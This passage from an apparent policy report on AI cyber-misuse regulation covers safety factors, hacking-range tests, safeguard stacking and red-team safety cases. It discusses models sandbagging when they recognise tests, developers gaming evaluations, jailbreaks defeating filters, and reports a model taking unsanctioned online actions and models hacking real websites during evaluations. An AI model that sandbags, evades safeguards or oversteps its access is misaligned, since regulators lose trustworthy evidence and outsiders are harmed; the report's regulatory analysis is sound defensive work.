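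Tests of dangerous capabilities often have far fewer attempts. If the 25% came from 5 successes in 20 attempts at one simulated attack, the same calculation would give a noise factor of about 1.6, and the system would fail the check. Noise also varies with the task. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which covers four longer tasks, 42% of agent-task combinations finished in some runs but not in others, ranging from 18% on one task to 72% on another. The public body can reduce this problem by requiring more runs. Developers that do more runs would get a lower noise factor, just as larger samples reduce the penalty in the Eurocode.

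Researchers have measured parts of the elicitation gap, but the results don't give one stable factor. Much depends on the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it plan and use tools. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds on five models, using a benchmark of general office and research tasks. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 percentage points excluding runs spoiled by a software fault, or by 14 points counting those runs as failures. GPT-5.5's score changed by only 6 points. One scaffold had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of these differences. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results didn't support this.

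He also cites an earlier comparison in which better elicitation raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a set of software tasks from 33% to 62.2%, a factor of 1.9. If the public body used 1.9 instead of 1.4 in the example, the adjusted score would be 53% and the developer would need stronger safeguards.

Test scores also depend on how much computing a model is allowed to use. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute gave models ten to a thousand times the usual budget of text to read and write during a task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger budgets raised scores substantially in several fields, including cybersecurity. Newer models reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a fixed budget can understate their abilities by more than it understated those of older models. An elicitation factor calibrated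 on last year's models would then be too small for this year's. This breaks the condition that the population stays the same, and testing more of the old models wouldn't fix it.

Unlike the scatter in a beam's strength, poor elicitation mostly lowers the score. The Eurocode treats systematic differences separately, with a conversion factor for effects such as size and moisture that make a material behave differently in a building than in a laboratory. An AI rule could do the same by first correcting for the average shortfall and then adding a margin for how much the shortfall varies. BSI also allows a smaller factor for a material that undergoes stricter inspection. By the same logic, a developer that tests with several scaffolds and a large budget should get a smaller elicitation factor.

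The scatter in uplift is much less certain. To calibrate the uplift factor, the public body would need to know how much real uplift varies between systems with the same score. That would take many comparable trials, and the existing ones are often too small or too different. Expert panels give ranges, but those show how much the experts disagree or how unsure they feel, not how much uplift varies between systems. The 1.5 in the example is therefore a judgement.

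### Calibration without failures

A critic could object that a factor calibrated without any record of failures is only a convention presented as a calculation, and this objection has some force even for buildings. BSI describes the Eurocode's failure probabilities as "only notional values" that don't necessarily match real failure rates. These values leave out human error, which strongly affects how often structures fail. The code deals with human error separately, through supervision and inspection, and recommends that an independent organisation check the design of high-consequence structures.

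Failure records aren't precise enough to determine what the factors should be either. The three formulas that countries may choose between give average β values from 3.74 to 3.48. Taken literally, the lowest value means nearly three times the probability of failure of the highest. Yet Köhler and colleagues know of no reports that any of these formulas has led to more failures in roughly 20 years of use.

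Defenders of the method can reply that the codes started from accepted practice and added the probability theory later. *Structural Reliability* (Taras, 2021) traces this history for steel. Around 1930, engineers divided the stress at which steel breaks by 3. By about 1950, they were dividing the lower stress at which it starts to deform permanently by about 1.7, and partial factors came into use around 1990. According to BSI, most of the Eurocode's factors come mainly from long experience of building. Committees then used reliability calculations to find where that experience had left some designs much safer than others. *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) notes that engineers are still debating the targets for the next generation of the codes.

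This reply justifies starting with a convention, but AI regulators have much less existing practice to draw on. By the time committees began to calibrate, engineers had decades of evidence from buildings that stood and some that collapsed. A collapse is also easy to recognise. If an AI system passes the check but adds $3 billion of harm a year instead of the permitted $1 billion, the extra losses may go unnoticed among hundreds of billions of dollars of other cybercrime. Unlike snow loads, attacks also concentrate on the systems with the weakest safeguards.

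A public body could still use the format now. It could set the first factors so that the check matches specialists' judgment on systems they already agree clearly do or don't need stronger safeguards. The noise factor can be based on statistics from the start, but the body should publish the uplift factor as a policy choice. It shouldn't attach a β or a failure probability to the rule as a whole, because β is very sensitive to scatter that nobody has measured well.

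## Test scores as inputs that can be checked

A test score can serve as a legal input only if another laboratory, following the same instructions, would get about the same score. If a rule only told developers to "test for hacking ability," two honest laboratories could put the same system on opposite sides of a limit. The best-documented case is The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network that supplied the 60% success rate in the cyber risk model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built it, and Folkerts and colleagues published results from it in 2026.

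### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The network has about 20 machines in four zones. An AI agent starts with a foothold inside it and must complete 32 steps to take control of the whole network. A human expert would need about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anterola and colleagues collected the results for most of the models below. The result for the newer version of Mythos Preview comes from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. UK AISI and the American institute, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and its result comes from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

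| Model | Released | Average steps | Full completions | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
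| Mythos Preview, newer version | – | – | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |

No model released before 2026 finished the attack, but some of these failures are weaker evidence than they seem. Only five of the Opus 4.5 runs used the full budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), and the others stopped at 10 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model has finished with less than 30 million, so the short runs had almost no chance. The five full runs all failed, which is compatible with a true success rate as high as 52%. Anterola and colleagues list the rate as below 5%. The runs alone can't establish that, although a model that completes 11 steps on average probably isn't close to finishing.

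AISI has since built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for the attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing this range, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Twelve successes in 12 runs show only that the true success rate is probably above 74%.

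### What the rule has to fix

The rule needs to specify the tasks and their version, because a benchmark's name alone doesn't identify the test. On the full CyberGym benchmark, which has 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws, the best systems solved about 20%. OpenAI reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5 on a subset of CyberGym, using its own test software. A developer free to choose between those two set-ups could determine its own regulatory status.

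The model's version matters just as much. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer checkpoint, a copy saved later in development, completed it in 6 of 10. That difference alone could be due to chance, because two identical models that each succeed about 45% of the time would differ by at least three completions in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. However, the newer checkpoint also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier one never completed, so the gain is probably real. A developer that tested an early checkpoint and released a later one would be submitting a score for a different system from the one it released.

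Scores also depend on the token budget. Anterola and colleagues report gains of up to 59% on The Last Ones when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task that the best models could reliably complete from roughly 2 hours of expert work to 14. If scores are still rising when the test stops, AISI treats the result as a lower bound. It is working on a "minimum informative budget", found by checking whether extra computing still lets the model solve harder tasks. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, by contrast, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

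The same token limit also costs different amounts with different models. A run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 but $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. An attacker with $85 could buy about 7 billion tokens from the cheaper model. Since a risk model is about what attackers can afford, a dollar budget may suit it better, with a token limit kept for comparing models over time.

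Tools and network access need limits too. AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a live internet connection so that it could download tools as a human attacker would, but didn't specify what else it could do online. OpenAI reports that the model took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the range. Clear limits protect outsiders and make the score repeatable, because the internet changes from one week to the next.

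The Zero Energy results raise two questions about how to grade a test whose goal is full control of a network. GPT-6 Astra's score counts only the runs that finished, so there has to be a rule for the others. If developers could discard broken runs freely, they might label successful runs as broken, which would understate the risk. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error in the test gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A success that depends on such an error shouldn't count until someone has repeated it without the error.

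Written out for The Last Ones, the specification might look like this:

- **Model:** the version the developer will release, with misuse filters switched off, and a new test after any further training that could raise its ability.
- **Task:** a numbered version of the range, reset before every run.
- **Budget:** at least 100 million tokens per run, and more if the average number of steps is still rising at that point.
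- **Tools:** a published list, with no internet access beyond a stored copy of permitted software.
- **Runs:** a number fixed and registered beforehand, with every log kept. The tester may replace a run only if the log shows an equipment fault.
- **Grading:** full control of the network, confirmed from the log by someone outside the developer.
- **Capability elicitation:** at least two scaffolds, including the developer's best, and repeated attempts whenever the model refuses.

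The filters are off during testing because the risk model accounts for them separately, through the exposure factor. A developer that tested with filters on and then claimed a lower exposure factor would get credit for the same filters twice.

### What ten runs can show

The intervals in the table come from the Clopper–Pearson method, which finds the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a result. For 2 completions in 10 attempts, the interval runs from 2.5% to 56%. At a true rate of 2.5%, there would be only a 2.5% chance of two or more completions, and at 56%, the same chance of two or fewer.

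If all 10 runs fail, the interval still reaches 31%, because a system with that true rate has a 0.69^10, or 2.5%, chance of failing every time. The limit drops to 26%, the figure used earlier for default values, if the whole 5% chance of error is on the upper side. The rule has to say which version it uses. With the one-sided version, ruling out a true rate of 5% takes 59 failures in a row:

0.95^58 = 0.051, but 0.95^59 = 0.048

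Ruling out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a success. AISI acknowledges that its samples are large enough to show that bigger budgets help, but too small to estimate true success rates precisely.

More runs on the same network show only how reliably a system breaks into that network, and another network might be easier or harder for it. A regulator that has the budget for 60 runs would often learn more from 20 runs on each of three networks than from 60 on one, even though the uncertainty interval for each network would be wider.

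### A trigger that one success sets off

Anterola and colleagues would apply their trigger when a system's completion rate on The Last Ones is distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of its Clopper–Pearson interval is above zero. They would fix the budget, the test software and the number of runs beforehand. They chose the lower end of the interval so that "a single noisy draw" wouldn't decide the outcome.

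It does turn on a single draw. A system with a true rate of exactly zero can never succeed, so one success rules out zero however many other runs fail. With one success in n runs, the lower end is

1 − 0.975^(1/n)

This is 0.25% for 10 runs and 0.0025% for 1,000, both above zero. Any completion would therefore set off the proposed trigger, so the confidence interval adds nothing to it. Kimi K3's one completion, for example, would have set it off. UK AISI and CAISI published that result four days before the date by which Moonshot AI planned to make the model downloadable.

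A regulator could demand stronger proof by requiring the lower end to exceed 5%, which takes at least three completions in 10. The next table compares how often each rule would trigger the safeguards.

| True completion rate | Any success in 10 runs | Any success in 59 runs | At least 3 successes in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 10% | 45% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 40% | 95% | 1% |
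| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | 32% |

The stricter standard of proof would miss a system with a 20% completion rate about two times in three. The published results for GPT-5.5 would also have led to different conclusions under this standard. The model completed 3 of 10 runs in AISI's result, which is enough to meet the standard, but only 2 of 10 in the result Anterola and colleagues took from OpenAI.

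There is a good case for acting on one success, because attackers can try again. If a run costs $85 and works 5% of the time, 59 runs cost about $5,000 and give a 95% chance of at least one success. Real defenders might notice the failed attempts, whereas The Last Ones doesn't penalise an agent for setting off alarms. Even so, a public body shouldn't assume that a low success rate is harmless. It should say openly that one success is the trigger and, if only one run succeeds, have someone read the log to rule out a faulty test.

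The more serious weakness is that a system escapes the trigger after 10 failures, which would happen 60% of the time for a system with a true rate of 5%. A developer would also want to do as few runs as the rule allowed. Reversing the burden of proof fixes both problems. The stronger safeguards then apply unless the developer shows that the true rate is below a chosen limit. For a limit of 5%, 59 failures would be enough, but 10 would not.

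The 59-run test can fail weak systems, since a system must fail every run to pass, and one with a true success rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of doing so. Longer tests that allow a few successes are fairer. A test that allows two successes in 124 runs also rules out a rate of 5%, and the 1% system would pass it 87% of the time. The developer has to choose the longer test before starting, because extending a test after each bad result gives a dangerous system extra chances to pass.

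### Choosing the test

In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues applied the three criteria from Murray's group (unsaturated, validated and relevant to the attack) to the available hacking tests. They excluded Cybench, which the malware workshop had used, because systems already scored about 93% on it. They kept BountyBench because systems solved at most 5 of 47 tasks on the first attempt, but made it a secondary measure because it covers only one phase of an attack. They chose The Last Ones as their main test because it covers a whole attack inside a network, although they noted that nobody had independently replicated it.

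That choice was soon outdated, because by late July the strongest American models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps. A saturated test can still work as a simple gate, since a system that completes it has shown the ability in question. But it is useless for an uplift conversion, which has to distinguish between stronger systems. A public body should therefore keep an old test for its trigger if the trigger still makes sense, and add harder tests for the upper part of the conversion table.

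It is harder to judge whether a test is relevant than whether it is saturated. The Last Ones has planted weaknesses and no active defenders, so success shows an ability to attack small, poorly defended networks. Zero Energy removed the planted weaknesses but still had no security team watching. FrontierCyber, a benchmark described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra left most of its medium and hard tasks unsolved and solved none at the top difficulty level. FrontierCyber is therefore both relevant and unsaturated, but it would be awkward as a legal test. Once a model finds a real flaw, the vendor should fix it, and the regulator then has to keep the old software or replace the task.

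*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines 26 popular benchmarks and lists 57 ways in which a benchmark can mislead someone making a decision, along with 196 remedies. Its scoring scheme, BenchRisk, gives each failure a severity between 0 and 1 and an initial likelihood of 1. Remedies then reduce the severity or the likelihood. For example, unlimited re-runs by developers have a severity of 0.8. Restricting them cuts the likelihood by 70%, which lowers the risk to 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24.

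All 26 benchmarks had significant risk in at least one of five areas: coverage, clarity, consistency, correctness and longevity. A regulator could use the list to reject unsuitable tests, but should be careful with the scores because the severities are judgements. When five of the researchers separately assessed one benchmark, they all agreed on only 117 of the 196 remedies.

### How a score can mislead

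Training on test items raises scores. This helps the developer on most benchmarks, but a developer facing a dangerous-capability test wants a low score. If a system is accidentally trained on published tasks, its higher score can trigger safeguards it doesn't need. A dishonest developer could also train the model to fail or refuse the same tasks while leaving its general hacking ability intact.

A simpler way to manipulate a score is to re-run the test until the result is convenient. A system that completes a task 20% of the time will fail all 10 runs of a test about 11% of the time. A developer that quietly repeats the 10-run test five times has a 43% chance of getting at least one result with no completions to submit. Registering every run in advance prevents this only if the regulator can see the computing logs.

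Capability elicitation can be weak without any dishonesty. AISI concedes that it probably understated the ability of open models slightly because it did no special work to get the best out of them. It also couldn't tell from the runs whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. This matters because an attacker could supply the plan.

The model can also distort the result. Studies since 2025 have found that leading models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and that some deliberately score lower when given a reason to. More runs wouldn't help, because the model could underperform in every one. Testers can look for warning signs, such as a model failing easier steps than ones it has completed. They can also briefly train a copy of the model on similar tasks, which tends to bring out an ability it already has. Neither method is certain to work,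 so a low score from a model that shows signs of recognising the test should be treated as missing evidence, and the protective default should apply.

### Private tests, public testers and spot checks

A regulator can make cheating harder by keeping its tasks private, because developers can't train on tasks they have never seen. The European Commission plans to do this with the tools it is buying. But privacy also makes it harder for outside researchers to validate the test and for developers to show that a task is faulty. The tasks may also stay secret only until their first use, because a developer can record every task when the regulator tests a closed model on the developer's servers. To prevent this, the regulator would need a contract that forbids recording or an isolated copy of the model. A practical compromise is to publish the test's design and some retired tasks, and to generate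 new variants for each official run. If a system does much worse on published tasks than on equally hard new ones, somebody may have trained it to fail the published ones.

If a public institute runs the tests, the developer can't choose which results to submit. This need not delay a product for long, since AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release, between 10 and 13 November. But public testers make mistakes too, as the setup error and the internet incident show, and they know less than the developer about how to get the best from a new model. The official score should therefore be the higher of two results, one from the institute's standard setup and one from the developer's best setup.

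Spot checks cost less than repeating every submission, but they catch less cheating. Suppose the regulator repeats one submission in five, with 10 new runs each time. If a developer reports no successes for a system with a true rate of 20%, the chance that the regulator picks that submission and sees at least one success is 0.2 × 0.89, or about 18%. To deter cheating, the penalty would have to be about 5.6 times what the developer saves by avoiding the safeguards. Mismatches can also occur without cheating. If an honest developer sees no successes in 10 runs of a system with a true rate of 5%, the regulator's 10 runs would still produce at least one success 40% of the time.

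These methods work best together. Developers could run the tests, subject to spot checks, for systems far below the trigger, and the institute could run them for any system close to it.

### Keeping the burden in proportion

Computing is a small part of the cost of this testing. The median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Constantin. At those prices, 59 runs would cost roughly $10,000 or $25,000, which is trivial for a company that can train such a system. Specialist staff, capability elicitation and building the range cost much more. A shared official range spreads the cost of building one, whereas if every developer had to build its own, small firms would pay about as much as large ones for results that nobody could compare.

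A small developer could still struggle if the rule covered many threat pathways and required new tests after every update. A short screening test would spare it most of the work. A system that gets through two of 32 steps at the full budget doesn't need another 50 runs. The cut-off for skipping the full test should be well below the average at which systems start to finish, because Kimi K3 finished once while averaging 17 steps, one more than Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished. After an update, the developer could repeat the screening test and run the full one only if the result had risen by more than chance would explain.

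## Inputs other than capability: access, safeguards and security

In November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. With safeguards off, both should get the same score on a hacking test. Any difference in risk comes from who can use each version and its safeguards, so a regulator's risk model has to include both in the exposure factor.

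### How access changes the estimate

With an open public service as the reference point of 1, Anterola and colleagues set separate exposure factors for five types of attacker, including these three:

| Access to the system | Low-skill criminals | Gangs that attack large companies | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Public service | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Public service with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
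| Vetted customers only | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| Developer's staff only | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

Downloadable models get a factor of 2 because anyone can copy them, retrain them and remove their safety features. In a vetted service, the factor for states is 90 times the factor for low-skill criminals, who rarely pass an identity check. The row for safety filters is odd because it implies that filters hinder states more than amateurs. Perhaps a request for help with a sophisticated attack is easier to recognise than a request for a persuasive email, but nobody has measured this.

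The formula behind the factor has five parts:

exposure factor = access × capability kept × throughput × share undetected + leakage

Access is the share of attackers of a given type who can get an account. Capability kept is how much dangerous help the system still gives them after refusals and filters, and throughput is how much of that help they can get. Leakage covers routes outside the normal service, such as theft of the weights (the files that contain the trained model).

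Vetting also changes which attackers matter most. In the cyber example, attacks on large companies account for 27% of the added harm under public access but about half under vetted access, because the model assumes that vetting stops professional gangs less often than it stops amateurs.

Leakage alone can use up all the exposure that the cyber example allows, which is 1.5%. If a thief publishes the weights, a vetted model becomes a downloadable one, with a factor of 2. A 0.75% chance of this each year would add 0.75% × 2, or 1.5%.

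### What the developer would have to measure

Six measurements cover most of the formula. The last column gives a rough judgement of how long each would stay useful.

| Measurement | Who holds the data | Possible proof | How quickly it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious applicants wrongly admitted | Developer and outside screening firms | Test applications by official testers | Months |
| Resistance of refusals and filters | Developer and red teams | Independent attacks on the version customers use | Days to weeks |
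| Share of misuse detected | Developer | Planted test cases and a second review of stored logs | Weeks, or at the next model release |
| Account takeover | Developer and affected customers | Login records and customer reports | Weeks |
| Weight security | Developer and cloud provider | Inspection and authorised break-in tests | Months, or at any major system change |
| Number of users | Developer and resellers | Account and billing records | Days, but easy to update |

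The number of users is the easiest input to count, but a developer can define "user" too narrowly. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* reports that the first restricted preview of Mythos went to about 150 organisations. Far more people had access to Anthropic's models through the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people used these platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Outside vendors screened these users, and Anthropic concedes in its risk report that many vendors couldn't have kept out even malicious people with basic technical skills. An official count should therefore include contractors and testing partners as well as customers.

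Staff-only access also carries more risk than a factor of about zero suggests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes new controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections. Thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* says that in one set of evaluations, the company's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found out only through a later review. An exposure factor built around human attackers would not count this kind of harm.

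Identity checks are hard to score because they establish who someone is, which may reveal little about their intentions. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use could support weapons development. A programme for biomedical researchers is meant to admit people with that kind of background. Official testers could measure how often false applications succeed, but they can't easily imitate a genuinely employed scientist with bad intentions.

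The best public evidence on refusals comes from AISI. The UK Government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. That is roughly a 40-fold improvement, but every system tested was still vulnerable. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that protection varies substantially between developers and types of misuse. A regulator therefore can't apply one company's result to another, or a result for biology to hacking.

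These results can expire quickly. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. By 1 July, a jailbreak had led the US government to impose export controls, and the model had returned with a new filter. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the filter blocks the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. This figure covers one known technique, so it would be a poor estimate of how often the filter stops attackers in general. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes sophisticated attackers who continuously test the company's safeguards.

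Developers also publish figures that look relevant but measure something else. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions. This figure measures how often users encounter the filters, not how much misuse gets through. For the next version, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The strength of that evidence depends on how many people looked for one, for how long, and with what incentive.

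The true detection rate for misuse is unknown because nobody knows how much misuse went unnoticed. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation for signs of misuse. It flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% and 94% figures exclude any misuse that both systems missed. The method has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, so any earlier detection rate based on those methods would have been too high.

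Even a 1% false-positive rate creates a lot of work for reviewers. Suppose 100 of every million conversations are harmful. A detector with a 78% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 78 of them, along with about 10,000 harmless ones. If nobody reviews the flags in time, the official model shouldn't count the 78 as detected.

### Why multiplying safeguards can mislead

In this invented illustration, a developer tests three safeguards separately. Identity checks wrongly admit 2% of attackers, 30% of attackers get past the refusals, and monitoring fails to detect 50%. Multiplying gives

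0.02 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.003, or 0.3%

This is well below the 1.5% target in the cyber example. As with the steps of an attack, multiplying the percentages works only if each one describes attackers who have got past the earlier safeguards. But the developer probably tested the refusals and monitoring on a general group of testers, and the few attackers who get through an identity check may be unusually skilled.

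In the worst case, the same skilled 2% of attackers get past all three safeguards, which misses the target. The separate tests could still give 2%, 30% and 50%, because many less skilled attackers can get past the refusals or the monitoring but not the identity check. In the cyber example, added harm would be about $1.4 billion a year instead of $0.2 billion, against a limit of $1 billion. The developer would miss the target whenever more than three-quarters of the attackers who passed the identity check also got past both other safeguards.

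Harm can also exceed 2%, because these percentages count attackers rather than damage. If the skilled 2% would cause 10% of the damage under public access, the exposure factor is 10%. Separate factors for each type of attacker would correct this. However, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, finds that company frameworks focus on low-skill attackers and generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced ones.

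Dependence between safeguards can also help the defender. An attacker who needs many attempts to get past a refusal gives the monitoring system more chances to detect the attack, so multiplying the safeguards' failure rates may overstate the risk. A regulator can't tell from separate tests which effect is larger.

Safeguards can also fail together because of a shared fault. Constantin reports that on Anthropic's feedback platforms, a setting meant for internal use turned off both the blocking of dangerous answers and the logging of flagged conversations. The fault lasted eleven months and affected about 133 million exchanges. A formula that credited blocking and monitoring separately would have been wrong about both. Because the transcripts had been stored, Anthropic could later have a model search them. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, and all but 62 of those came from Anthropic's own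 teams or from deliberate safety testing.

A small allowance for shared faults changes the illustration considerably. If a fault removes every safeguard for some share of the year, then

exposure factor = share of year with fault × 1 + share without fault × 0.003

This reaches 1.5% when the fault lasts 1.2% of the year, or a little over four days.

An official formula therefore shouldn't multiply separately tested safeguards by default. It could count only the strongest one, which gives 2% in the illustration, and allow a lower figure once the developer has tested all the safeguards together. In the earlier example where identity checks and filters each cut exposure to 20%, the developer would get a factor of 20% instead of 4% until it tested them together. The public body should also add an allowance for shared faults, based on how often they occur and how long developers take to notice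 them.

### From red-team effort to a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could test most of its safeguards together. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one addresses misuse by novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who would need at least two weeks to attempt a large-scale attack.

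Specialists first write a set of harmful requests that represents the help such a person would need. A red team then tries to get useful answers from the protected system. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards. Partial answers get partial credit, based on how much they help compared with an unprotected model's answers.

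Account bans are tested separately because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second red team measures how large that penalty should be.

The method then turns the extra time into risk. If an attacker needs a certain number of working days to reach a given chance of success with an unprotected model, safeguards delay that point:

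days needed with safeguards = working days + days spent getting past safeguards

Some attackers give up before then, so the chance of success in the basic equation becomes an average that depends on how long attackers persist.

Suppose an attack takes 60 days with an unprotected model and then has a 10% chance of success. The red team's results imply that safeguards would add 90 days. If 40% of novices would persist for 60 days but only 5% for 150, the average chance of success falls from 4% to 0.5%. Assuming they would have no chance without AI, the exposure factor is 0.5 ÷ 4, or 12.5%. (These figures are invented.)

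In the original design, the developer's specialists estimate most of these quantities, so the design is an internal model. A public body could instead set the values for the number of attempts, the damage and attackers' persistence, and take only the red-team results from the developer. It would also have to set the red team's incentives. Clymer and colleagues recommend paying red-team members for success and excluding anyone who owns shares in the developer.

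Testing continues after release, because many more people can then look for weaknesses. If the risk is forecast to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, the risk took three months to cross the limit after the safeguards suddenly stopped working, because attacks take time to prepare. The paper acknowledges that the one-month period is arbitrary, and it would be far too long for an attack that needs only a few answers.

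The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts and treats time as the only way AI affects success. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Using its dollar or casualty estimates directly would be a mistake, but the time testers need is actually measured and reflects the combined effect of refusals and filters. Other types of attacker would require a separate test with skilled, well-funded testers.

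### Ways to check the developer's evidence

Official red-teaming has the strongest record so far. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated over 30 models since November 2023, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It found dozens of vulnerabilities when it tested biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic. A May 2026 agreement with Microsoft also covers safeguard testing. These tests provide direct evidence about refusals and filters but little about the security of model weights. They also rely on companies' cooperation, and AISI has shared most results only with governments and developers.

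An on-site audit can cover what outside testers can't reach. Inspectors can compare written policies with the settings in use, examine access records and interview staff. An audit that checked every route to the model might have found the fault on Anthropic's feedback platforms. Outside reviews so far, including one of Anthropic's risk report by METR, an independent evaluation group, have largely depended on the developer's consent. In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues knew of no body that could compel the audits a common threshold would need. The European Commission's new powers come closest, but its evaluation unit is too small to inspect every developer often.

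Secure computation would let a regulator analyse private logs without reading them. The developer supplies encrypted records, the regulator's program runs on them, and only agreed totals come out. Researchers in Boston used this approach to study pay gaps without seeing individual employers' payroll data. Chat logs are much larger and harder to interpret, so that study shows only that the principle works. The method also can't detect records the developer never supplied. For example, the system on Anthropic's feedback platforms didn't log flagged conversations, so a secure count of the flags would have returned zero.

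With hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about the software it is running. Apple has used this since 2024 in its Private Cloud Compute service, where a phone sends data only to servers that can prove they run published software. An AI regulator could use it to confirm that customers get the same filter the red team tested. Attestation wouldn't show that the filter works or that no unfiltered copy runs elsewhere. Academic researchers have defeated attestation when they had physical access to the machines, which a developer or its cloud provider always has.

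Incident reports require few resources and reveal failures that tests missed. Anterola and colleagues expect the reports required by the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 to improve future exposure values. But a developer can report only what it notices, so a low count may mean weak monitoring. Reports can also be out of date when they are published. Anthropic's came out on 14 August 2026 and covered events up to 15 July.

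Penalties for false statements make all this evidence more credible. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The EU AI Act allows fines for misleading information. These penalties deter lying but do little about honest mistakes, so the regulator still needs tests that don't rely on what the developer believes.

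A workable rule would combine these methods and give each result an expiry date. Official testers might attack the filters every month and after each major change, while auditors inspect weight security once a year. If a developer let a result expire, the protective default would apply again.

### Why downloadable models are simpler

Most of this checking is unnecessary for an AI model that anyone can download. The developer can't revoke access, monitor private copies or force users to keep the filters. The official risk model can therefore use one fixed exposure factor, such as the 2 in the table, with no credit for identity checks, refusals or account bans. The regulator mainly has to verify the capability score.

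Some protections change the model itself. A developer might remove dangerous material from the training data, or try to make the model forget it afterwards. The capability test should cover these measures. Testers should also try to restore the dangerous ability by retraining the model, because Clymer and colleagues report that current methods of making a model forget are fragile. If the ability stays low after a serious attempt, the developer gets credit through a lower score.

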